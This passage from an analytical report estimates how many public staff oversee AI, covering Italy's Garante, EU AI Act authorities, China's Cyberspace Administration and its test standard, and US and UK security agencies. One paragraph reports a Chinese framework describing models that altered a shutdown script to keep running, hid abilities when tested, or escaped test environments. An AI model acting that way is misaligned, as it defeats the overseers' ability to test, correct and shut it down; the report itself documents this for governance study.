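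The Garante has nevertheless stopped two leading chatbots. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, produced inaccurate statements about real people and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object and asking users to confirm their age.

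The second case was quicker. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, which personal data they collected, where it came from and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

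A small agency with no expertise in weapons or cyberattacks has shown that a European state can halt a frontier AI service within days.

It is much less clear that these orders would help against a catastrophe. OpenAI returned to Italy with a better privacy notice, but it did not have to make its model any less capable. If the model had been able to guide someone through making a pathogen in March, it could still have done so in May. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so people in Italy could download it and run it on their own computers whatever happened to the app. A virus made with a chatbot's help in another country would reach Italy anyway.

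National authorities also now have less legal room for such quick action. In March 2023 OpenAI had no base in the EU, so each national authority could act alone. In 2024 it made its Irish company responsible for European users, so the Irish regulator now normally leads. Other authorities can still issue urgent orders, but these are temporary and apply only within their own territory.

### National authorities under the EU AI Act

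The EU's AI Act could add more overseers than all the regulators above. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The law firm CMS puts the number of market surveillance authorities at about 2,000 in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Together they could still employ fewer AI specialists than Ofcom if most are toy, lift or machinery inspectorates that have never hired any.

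Governments have been slow to name their authorities under the EU AI Act. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) reports that 13 member states had announced none a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. The other 14 relied mostly on existing institutions. By 17 June 2026, nine states had named both kinds of authority and 12 had draft laws pending, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Germany's cabinet approved its draft law only in February 2026. France plans to divide the work among authorities that businesses already know, with its economy ministry as coordinator. ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, which describes a database of the authorities, still lists Bulgaria and Iceland as undefined.

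The Commission should already have better staff numbers, because the Act requires member states to report on the money and staff of their authorities, first by August 2025 and then every two years. Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, sent governments a letter with practical guidance on these reports. If published, they would be the best source for this part of the count. Without them, a guess of 5 to 30 AI overseers per member state gives 135 to 810 FTEs across the EU's 27 members. This range is too wide to show anything except how much the count depends on the missing reports.

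The authorities act mainly after a product reaches the market. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act follows product-safety law, under which a company must show through a formal assessment that its high-risk system meets the rules, but doesn't need a public authority to authorise it first. The authorities also have to run or join sandboxes, similar to the MHRA's Airlock, in which companies can test a system under supervision. Ahern notes that sandboxes take a lot of staff and help few companies. An authority that put five of its eight AI specialists into a sandbox would have three left for all other companies.

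The 2026 changes to the Act gave these authorities more time. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until then, the authorities have less to enforce and work mainly on the Act's bans on certain uses and its transparency rules. Governments could use the delay to recruit staff, but it could also lead them to put off recruiting.

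Another part of the package moves work to the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the changes, estimated that the Office would need 53 FTEs for its new tasks, which included overseeing more AI systems and running an EU-level sandbox. Internal moves would fill 15 of these, leaving 38 new posts, close to the 40 contract posts in one of the two conflicting reports about the Office's recruitment. The Commission expected national governments to save money because they would no longer oversee the AI systems transferred to the Office. The total number of European overseers could therefore rise by fewer than 38, or fall.

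The transfer also leaves national authorities with a weaker link to frontier AI. According to CMS, when the developer of a general-purpose model also supplies an AI agent built on it, supervision should in principle stay with the AI Office. Frontier developers sell many of the most capable agents themselves, so a national inspector is more likely to see a recruitment tool that a local company has built on somebody else's model. If she suspects that the model itself is dangerous, she can ask the EU's panel of scientific experts for help, according to EPRS's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), but the power to act against the model lies in Brussels.

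### Whether to count these staff

The table gives the ranges for seven regulators. It leaves out the financial regulators, because none of the figures above gives a starting point for them, and the AI Act authorities, because their range is so large that it would obscure the others.

| Regulator | Figure behind the estimate | AI overseers (FTEs) | Closest link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
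| FDA device centre | About 1,760 staff, 2025 | 18–88 | Almost none |
| MHRA | 3 AI staff in 2024, 7.5 forecast | 3–15 | Almost none |
| NHTSA | 4 specialists left, 2025 | 4–25 | Vehicle cyber security |
| Ofcom | About 60 AI experts, 2025 | 30–60 | Attacks on telecoms networks |
| FTC | Allowance | 10–30 | Documents on developers |
| CMA | Allowance | 10–40 | Agreements between developers |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 1,040 FTEs, 2026 | 10–31 | Almost none |
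| Total | | 85–289 | |

The Garante's two orders are the best argument for counting regulators' staff. Regulators also have skills that model testers usually lack. An experienced inspector knows how to get evidence from an unwilling company and how to write an order that will survive a court challenge. A government that passed a law on frontier models would need such people at once, and would probably look for them in these agencies.

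These regulators also know where harm would occur. If testers discover that a model can find flaws in a certain kind of network equipment, Ofcom is better placed than the testers to find out which phone companies use that equipment and how long they would need to replace it.

The best reason to leave these regulators out of the count is that almost none of them examine the underlying model, as in the case of the cancer referral tool. Their orders are based on privacy, product safety or competition, and a company can comply without making its model any safer in the sense that matters here. Even at the top of the range, most of the 289 people would be checking scanners, deepfakes and data policies.

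That objection applies only to the narrow count. Even if these seven regulators spent 5% of their AI time on catastrophic risk, which seems generous for most of them, they would add only 4 to 14 FTEs to it. The financial regulators might change the narrow count more than all seven together, since they employ far more people and have a stronger reason to prepare for AI-aided attacks. Surveying bank supervisors about the hours they spend preparing for such attacks would therefore be more useful than a better headcount of the FDA.

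## China's Cyberspace Administration and the bodies around it

A company usually has to pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China. The CAC can therefore keep a service off the market, which CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute cannot do. Its local offices probably employ far more people than either body, but most of those employees police websites, and the official AI tests mainly concern politics and discrimination.

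### A Party office and a state regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is one organisation with two official names. It writes rules, imposes fines and represents China abroad under its state name, and it is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping. Listing the Party office and the state regulator separately would therefore count the same people twice. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the CAC to an internet office that the government created in 2011 within its propaganda system. The CAC has come under the Party's Central Committee since 2018, and in 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

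The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi shows the CAC's power and its secrecy. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a security review, stopped the company from signing up new users and soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove its apps. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion but withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

DigiChina found in 2022 that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had not released a budget, an organisation chart, or the document in which Chinese agencies normally set out their duties, structure and staffing. The CAC has offices in the provinces and in many cities and counties, each with its own budget. Some of the relevant experts work for technical bodies under its authority. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) names two of these, the national computer emergency team (CNCERT/CC) and TC260,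 the committee that writes China's cyber security standards. A count of staff at the CAC's headquarters would miss nearly everyone in the local offices and technical bodies.

### How a service gets approved

The rules for chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains, they apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes most chatbots open to the public. The procedure has roughly five steps:

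1. The company works out which route applies. A service with its own model needs a full review, which officials call filing. An app that simply calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a shorter registration with the local office.
2. The company tests the service and writes a safety assessment.
3. It submits the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, which examines the documents and can question the model itself.
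4. The provincial office passes the application to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the service goes on a public list.
5. The company launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number. It has to keep monitoring the answers and repeat its assessment after important updates to the model.

Companies therefore do most of the testing themselves. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, telling companies how to assess their own services and to submit the report when filing. A national standard with the same title replaced it as the main reference on 1 November 2025. The new standard is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the benchmark that large models have to meet in practice.

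*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard, sets out three banks of test questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers, and the company must update it every month. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks the standard lists.

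The other two banks have at least 500 questions each. One contains questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those that testers try. The other contains questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all.

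By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026). The notices count only successful applications, so they do not show how often the CAC rejects an application.

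### What the tests ask about

For the largest question bank, the standard requires at least 50 questions on each risk under "socialist core values" or discrimination and at least 20 on each of the others, a minimum of 1,130 in total.

| Group of risks | Risks listed | Minimum questions | Share of the 1,130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 35% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 40% |
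| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 9% |
| Personal rights, including privacy | 7 | 140 | 12% |
| Accuracy and usefulness | 2 | 40 | 4% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Three of the eight risks in the first row are political in a narrow sense: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image. They account for 150 questions, or 13%. The rest include terrorism, pornography and false information. Privacy accounts for 40 questions, about 4%.

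A company can meet the standard without asking a single question about pathogens or nerve agents. It could still put questions about bomb-making under terrorism, or questions about poisons under harm to another person's health. In a bank of 2,000 questions, it also chooses the subjects of 870, as long as they fit the list of 31 risks. An early draft of the test rules mentioned long-term dangers such as deceptive AI and biological weapons, but none of these is on the list.

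The 90% pass mark is also unsuitable for mass harm, though a 10% failure rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that sometimes repeats a prejudice. The mark allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. If 20 of the questions asked for help growing a pathogen, a model could give useful answers to all 20 and still reach 90%.

These tests also cover a model's answers, which are only part of what a frontier tester needs to assess. A model may refuse every forbidden question and still be able to break into a hospital network when someone connects it to the right software.

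### Estimating the staff

Local budgets give a very rough idea of the size of the whole workforce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put average spending on "cyberspace affairs" in 2020 at about $12.2 million per province, $960,000 per city and $280,000 per county. Across 31 provinces, 400 cities and 3,000 counties, that comes to about $1.6 billion. The total excludes the national office, for which CSET had no figure.

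If a quarter to a half of that money paid for staff, at $30,000 to $50,000 per post, the local offices had about 8,000 to 27,000 people. Both assumptions are guesses, and the budgets also have to cover things like monitoring software.

Few of these people can be working mainly on AI. According to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026), local branches called in 5,811 websites and platforms for talks in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. That work covered online content, data security and personal information in general. A county official who spends the week getting rumours removed from social media does not count as overseeing AI. If 1% of local staff spend at least half their time on AI, they contribute 80 to 270 FTEs.

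The number of applications gives a separate estimate of staffing. From July to October 2026, 257 services completed filing and 357 apps completed registration, a pace of about 770 filings and 1,070 registrations a year. If each filing takes 10 to 40 working days of officials' time, each registration takes two to five, and an official works 220 days a year, the reviews require 45 to 165 FTEs.

This second estimate is probably too low, because it omits failed applications and the officials who check AI services after launch. The work is also unevenly spread across provinces. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) reported that Shanghai had 211 services by early August, while a poor inland province may have very few. A range of 45 to 270 FTEs covers the results of both methods. It rests on weaker evidence than the range for any of the testing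 institutes, and one published staffing plan from a large province would improve it a great deal.

### Statements about catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have written much more about catastrophic risk than the test standard suggests. The main text is TC260's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that its second version, from September 2025, kept the Party's focus on information content but also responded to advances in AI over the preceding year.

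TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published a year after the second version, describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep running, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or escaped a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control, and it calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

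Some public staff must have spent time on this text. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre as two of the bodies that worked on it under the CAC's guidance. That staff time belongs in the narrow count, but drafting guidelines may take a few people a few months, and it leaves no permanent team.

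Wang Zhiwei, an official at the data and technology centre, said in CNR's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's statement is better evidence about staffing than the framework itself, because Wang works at one of the bodies that would do the tests.

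The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced broader plans on 3 November 2026. According to *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026), it promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The announcement added no overseers, but a law could eventually add some, since someone would have to read the disclosures and act on them.

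Later that month *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slower development. Officials read *Qiushi* for signs of what the leadership wants, so the essay may make it easier for an agency to request staff positions in this area, but it is not evidence that any agency has them.

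Plans for AI agents are at a similar stage. The CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry have jointly issued opinions on agents, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026). For sensitive sectors, the opinions direct regulators to decide where companies may use agents and to apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the present rules do not cover agents, except by making providers liable for their services.

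### Other ministries, laboratories and the safety association

The national standard names 84 main drafters and 41 organisations. More than half of the organisations are companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, and many others are universities. The number of drafters is not a useful count of overseers, because some of them work for employers that have to pass the test.

The list is more useful as a guide to which public bodies have AI testers. It includes CNCERT/CC and two institutes of the industry ministry, one for electronics standards and one for industrial information security. The planning agency's State Information Center, Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part.

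ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that the police institute also published a set of test questions with the benchmark group SuperCLUE in December 2024, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The newsletter revisited three prominent Chinese safety benchmarks to see whether anyone was still maintaining them, and ended with a reminder to check again long after the first excitement. A headcount calls for the same caution, because a team that existed when a benchmark was launched may since have moved on.

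Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute with no power to stop a model's release, has done some of the work closest to what the narrow count covers. In July 2025 it and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and the laboratory's researchers tested leading models for dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological and cyber attacks. The laboratory also builds models, so only the staff who test other developers' models would count as overseers.

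China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the association and noted how little had been reported about it. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, which suggests that most of the people involved work for the member institutions. Under the payroll rule, any public staff among them are counted at those institutions, and the association adds to the total only if it has its own employees.

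No published figure supports a range for any of these laboratories and institutes, so the estimate of 45 to 270 excludes them. A few dozen people who test frontier models for weapons risks could matter more to the narrow count than all of the CAC's reviewers.

### Whether the CAC's staff should count

One reason to include the reviewers in the count is that they can keep a service off the market. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that the existing assessments, monitoring and emergency procedures could be extended to more severe threats. If the government added weapons questions to the standard and raised the pass mark for them, every new filing would have to meet the revised standard.

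That power has gaps in covering catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures cover only services for the public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. Filing also does not recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Even for public services, CSET's translators of the standard think it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

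The argument for leaving the reviewers out of the count is that their main purpose is censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that the Chinese state means the same thing by AI safety as researchers elsewhere, and calls parts of its approach unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The compulsory questions support this argument, because checking whether a chatbot gives the approved account of Chinese history does not help prevent a pandemic.

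The reviewers still belong in the broad count, which includes staff whether or not the rules they apply are good. It includes CAISI's staff when they study how Chinese models repeat Party narratives, so it would be inconsistent to exclude the Chinese officials who test for departures from those narratives. If the reviewers have their own row, readers who object to counting censors can subtract them.

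The World Internet Conference's index also separates control over AI releases from testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* treats filing requirements as a sign that a government can control releases, and assesses red teaming and other testing under a different heading, so a country can do well on one and badly on the other.

The table shows how each choice changes a running total. The total starts at 379 to 633 FTEs, the combined range for the bodies that already have usable ranges (CAISSI, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and the seven sector regulators).

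| Treatment of the CAC | FTEs added | Running broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out its reviewers | 0 | 379–633 |
| Count staff who mainly oversee AI | 45–270 | 424–903 |
| Count everyone in its local offices | 8,000–27,000 | about 8,400–27,600 |

Counting the whole agency would change the total more than counting censors would. Including the AI reviewers could raise the total by almost half, but including everyone at the agency would make it more than 20 times as large, with the rest of the world making up only a tiny share.

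The CAC's reviewers would add no more than 14 FTEs to the narrow count, compared with roughly 130 to 230 from the UK institute. This assumes that 5% of their work concerns catastrophic risk, which allows generously for work on the frameworks and on AI-aided cyberattacks. The compulsory questions suggest a share close to zero. Applying 5% to the entire local workforce would add 400 to 1,350 FTEs and make China appear to lead the world in work on catastrophic risk, but only because the count would include people who remove social media posts.

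Some reviewers would count as redeployable staff. Within three months, and with specialist help, a reviewer who already runs question banks could probably start testing whether models refuse to help with weapons. Measuring what a model can do as an agent on a real network takes different skills, which CNCERT/CC is more likely to have than a provincial content office.

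## Defence, intelligence and cyber agencies

Security agencies employ many of the officials best placed to judge whether a frontier model could help someone build a nuclear weapon or break into a military network. Some of these agencies keep their staff numbers secret, and much of their AI work is using the technology rather than overseeing it, so the count has to start with what their staff do.

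### Four kinds of AI work

Most AI work at security agencies is one of four jobs:

- building and using AI, such as software that translates intercepted messages
- protecting AI systems from attack, for example by stopping a foreign spy service from stealing a model's weights
- testing models for knowledge or skills that would help with weapons or cyberattacks
- controlling exports of the chips that developers need to train and run AI

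Testing other developers' models counts as oversight, unlike building or using AI. An official who writes security guidance for private developers or checks their defences belongs in the broad count, but one who only secures her own agency's chatbot does not, because she isn't overseeing anyone.

The broad count should also include the officials who administer chip export controls, because they decide which foreign developers may buy the hardware for frontier models. They examine the buyer and the chip and may never see a model.

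Ordinary network defence falls outside all four jobs. Someone who helps a hospital repair a software flaw does much the same work whether a person or an AI model found the flaw. She counts as an AI overseer only if her main job is defending against AI-aided attacks.

### The NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects military and intelligence networks. It uses AI, protects it and tests it.

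The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA was already trying out a version of Anthropic's Mythos. Its staff used the model to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. These staff count as users of AI rather than overseers, however much they learn about the model.

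The NSA's AI Security Center, which NSA (2026) now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center, is responsible for protection. The NSA created it to bring together existing AI security work, as Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reported, so its staff were not necessarily all new. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House directs the NSA to work through the centre with willing companies to secure their most advanced AI. This can include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet employees and running joint exercises in which people attack a model. The dangers named in the memorandum include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers.

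Testing is the newest job. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June, sets up the following process:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the cyber agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on passes the threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model over the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
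4. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day preview. It also quotes a critic, Christopher Koopman, who pointed out that a developer that declines to take part can still be given the label. The White House told developers in August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which is a large gap because anyone can download them.

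The NSA may have more power in practice than the order gives it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names no source and does not identify the models. If this is right, some NSA staff are closer to regulators than to advisers, and a count should list their legal powers as "informal, reported".

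VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins credited the Commerce Department's testing centre, now CAISSI, with the government's deepest AI expertise. The two judgements may concern different skills, since an agency can be better than any other at hacking and cryptography without knowing the most about how language models behave.

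A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold the number of its employees, as well as their names and salaries. VandeHei reports that tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work in the Fort Meade compound that houses its headquarters, but that figure is far too broad to use as a count of AI staff.

### Other American agencies

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office mainly helps the armed forces buy, build and use AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together those contracts could be worth 80 times CAISI's annual allocation, but hardly any of the money pays for oversight. A few of the office's staff may help test models for other agencies, so 0 to 10 FTEs seems a fair estimate of its oversight capacity.

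The office's role could grow. In May 2026, Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* that officials were discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government. Those testers would count as overseers, because their findings would affect which AI systems other public bodies use.

The Energy Department, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, owns the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The three main ones, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, together have more than 40,000 employees. Nearly all of them work for contractors that run the laboratories for the government. Under the payroll rule, they go on a separate line of the count, even though the government pays for their work and decides what they work on.

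CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and advises companies that run power grids, hospitals and other essential services. It shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,500 by mid-year. The June order directed it to issue binding directives on the defence of civilian federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, sometimes including covered frontier models. Most of that work is network defence rather than AI oversight. If 0.2% to 1.6% of the 2,500 employees mainly oversee AI, CISA adds 5 to 40 FTEs to the count.

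The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of many products, including machine tools and aircraft parts. It had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 and between 500 and 600 staff. Its licensing officers decide whether a foreign company may buy advanced chips, and its agents investigate smuggling. The bureau can stop a shipment and fine the seller, while CAISSI has no comparable powers over developers. If 5% to 20% of the bureau's staff work mainly on AI chips, it adds 25 to 120 FTEs to the count.

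### British agencies

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies and public bodies on cyber security and helps them after serious attacks. It is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Its AI work includes guidance for developers, published with CISA and other partners in 2023, and assessments of how AI will change cyberattacks. Staff whose main work is writing these documents belong in the broad count. The figure of 5 to 40 FTEs for them is a guess based on the number of tasks.

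The AI Security Institute does most of the testing of frontier models in Britain, so the NCSC does less of it than the NSA. The Ministry of Defence's AI teams are users of AI and mostly serve the British forces. Britain's export licensing officials seldom have to consider advanced AI chips, because British factories make few of them.

Unlike its American counterparts, AWE, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, has been a public body since 2021. This matters for the count because any of its scientists who tested a frontier model would be on a public payroll.

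### The TRAINS task force

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of agencies that began testing AI for national security risks in November 2024. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) lists the Pentagon's AI office and the NSA among the taskforce's founding members. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) says it is one of ten national laboratories that joined.

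DataGuidance lists five areas that the task force covers. Each suits the expertise of particular members, although no published document specifies who does what in a test.

| Area | Members with the closest expertise |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological security | Energy Department and its laboratories |
| Chemical and biological security | Energy laboratories, National Institutes of Health |
| Cyber security | NSA, CISA |
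| Critical infrastructure | Department of Homeland Security, including CISA |
| Conventional military capabilities | Defense Department |

In its March slides, NIST (2026) named six members, with CAISSI in the chair, and more agencies have joined since.

NIST explains that evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and that developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Weaker safeguards make the tests much more informative, because a tester learns very little about what a model knows if it refuses to discuss nerve agents. The agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons scientist can ask questions that she could not write down elsewhere.

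TRAINS borrows these people. According to MeriTalk, each member lends its expertise, equipment and resources. The task force therefore adds nothing to *N*.

Borrowing staff can still raise the narrow count. Suppose a CISA analyst who works full time on AI security guidance for small companies starts spending two days a week on TRAINS tests of a frontier model's hacking skills. CISA has the same number of AI overseers, but the narrow count rises by 0.4 FTE because that time now goes to catastrophic risk. If the borrowed person is a chemist who spends one day a week on the tests, neither total changes. AI is not her main job, so her hours go in the note beside the totals.

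### Why some part-time experts are hard to replace

The hours in that note may be among the most valuable in the whole count. To judge whether a model's account of a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know how real weapons work. US law treats such information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. A physicist without access to it could tell that an answer sounded plausible, but might not notice whether it was useless because one dimension was wrong, or correct and therefore dangerous.

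The test questions can be secret too, since a good question shows which step a bomb-maker would find difficult. To do this work, an AI engineer hired by CAISI would need a security clearance, a reason for access that the Energy Department accepted, and probably years of work beside people who already knew the subject.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration used some of this knowledge to build a filter that can check conversations without taking up an expert's time. It separates dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about reactors or medicine. The government's experts supplied indicators of dangerous questions, and the company wrote artificial conversations to train and test the filter. Anthropic announced in 2025 that the filter had been right about 96% of the time in early tests.

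For example, six weapons scientists who each spend one day a week testing frontier models for nuclear risks supply 1.2 FTEs. Losing them could end reliable testing of this kind for years, whereas a regulator that lost 1.2 FTEs from a team reading companies' privacy notices could cover most of the work with its remaining staff. For nuclear-risk testing, the *N* in the 1/*N* rule should be the number of people able to do it, which may be very small.

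VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI this year that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken any encryption but believed they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. OpenAI and Anthropic have since jointly said that their researchers independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that the discoveries pose no immediate threat.

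A count of the government's AI overseers made in the spring would probably have left out the NSA's codebreakers, since few of them work on AI built by others, but by the summer the government needed them to judge what the models had found.

### Buying models and judging them

The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered, but it also wants to use the best ones, which could affect its judgement. Designating a model as covered can bring up to 30 days of early access, so the agency has a reason to do so generously. Because the NSA breaks into foreign networks, it may also value a model's hacking skills too much to press for weakening them. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the agency might prefer to exploit it before the maker repairs it.

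The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a large customer can apply. Anthropic had restricted some military uses of its models and declined to relax certain safeguards. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA has special arrangements to use Anthropic's models, although parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. No public evidence suggests that the Pentagon dispute has influenced a test, but outsiders could not tell because the benchmark and its results are secret.

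Defenders of the arrangement can reply that users have strong reasons to want safe systems. A commander doesn't want a model that ignores orders, hides what it can do or leaks plans. NSPM-11, the June memorandum that calls for rapid adoption of frontier models, also requires them to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. People who use a model every day may notice faults that a month of testing would miss. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models useful for hacking and defence. He wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

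This reply works well for loss of control, where the user and the public want the same thing, but it is much weaker for misuse. A model that finds flaws in any network and does exactly what its operator asks is an excellent tool for the NSA but dangerous in a criminal's hands. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability, so the conflict is greatest where the agency has most authority.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure buildings and technical staff, but several depend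 heavily on the Defense Department, which buys the models.

The government could also give CAISI a larger part in the classified tests, since CAISI has no military use for the models. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) relayed a report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models. A month later, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let the spy agencies and the department work together.

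The count includes overseers who have a conflict of interest. NSA staff who run the classified benchmark count as overseers because they examine models that others have built and may soon sell. The count excludes staff who check only whether the NSA itself can safely use a model. Some people probably do both, and they are counted if their oversight work meets the half-time threshold.

### The Super Intelligence Force

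On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) described Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its joint heads. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members. By December it was clear that Clayton chairs the group and Ferguson is one of three vice chairs, alongside Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office.

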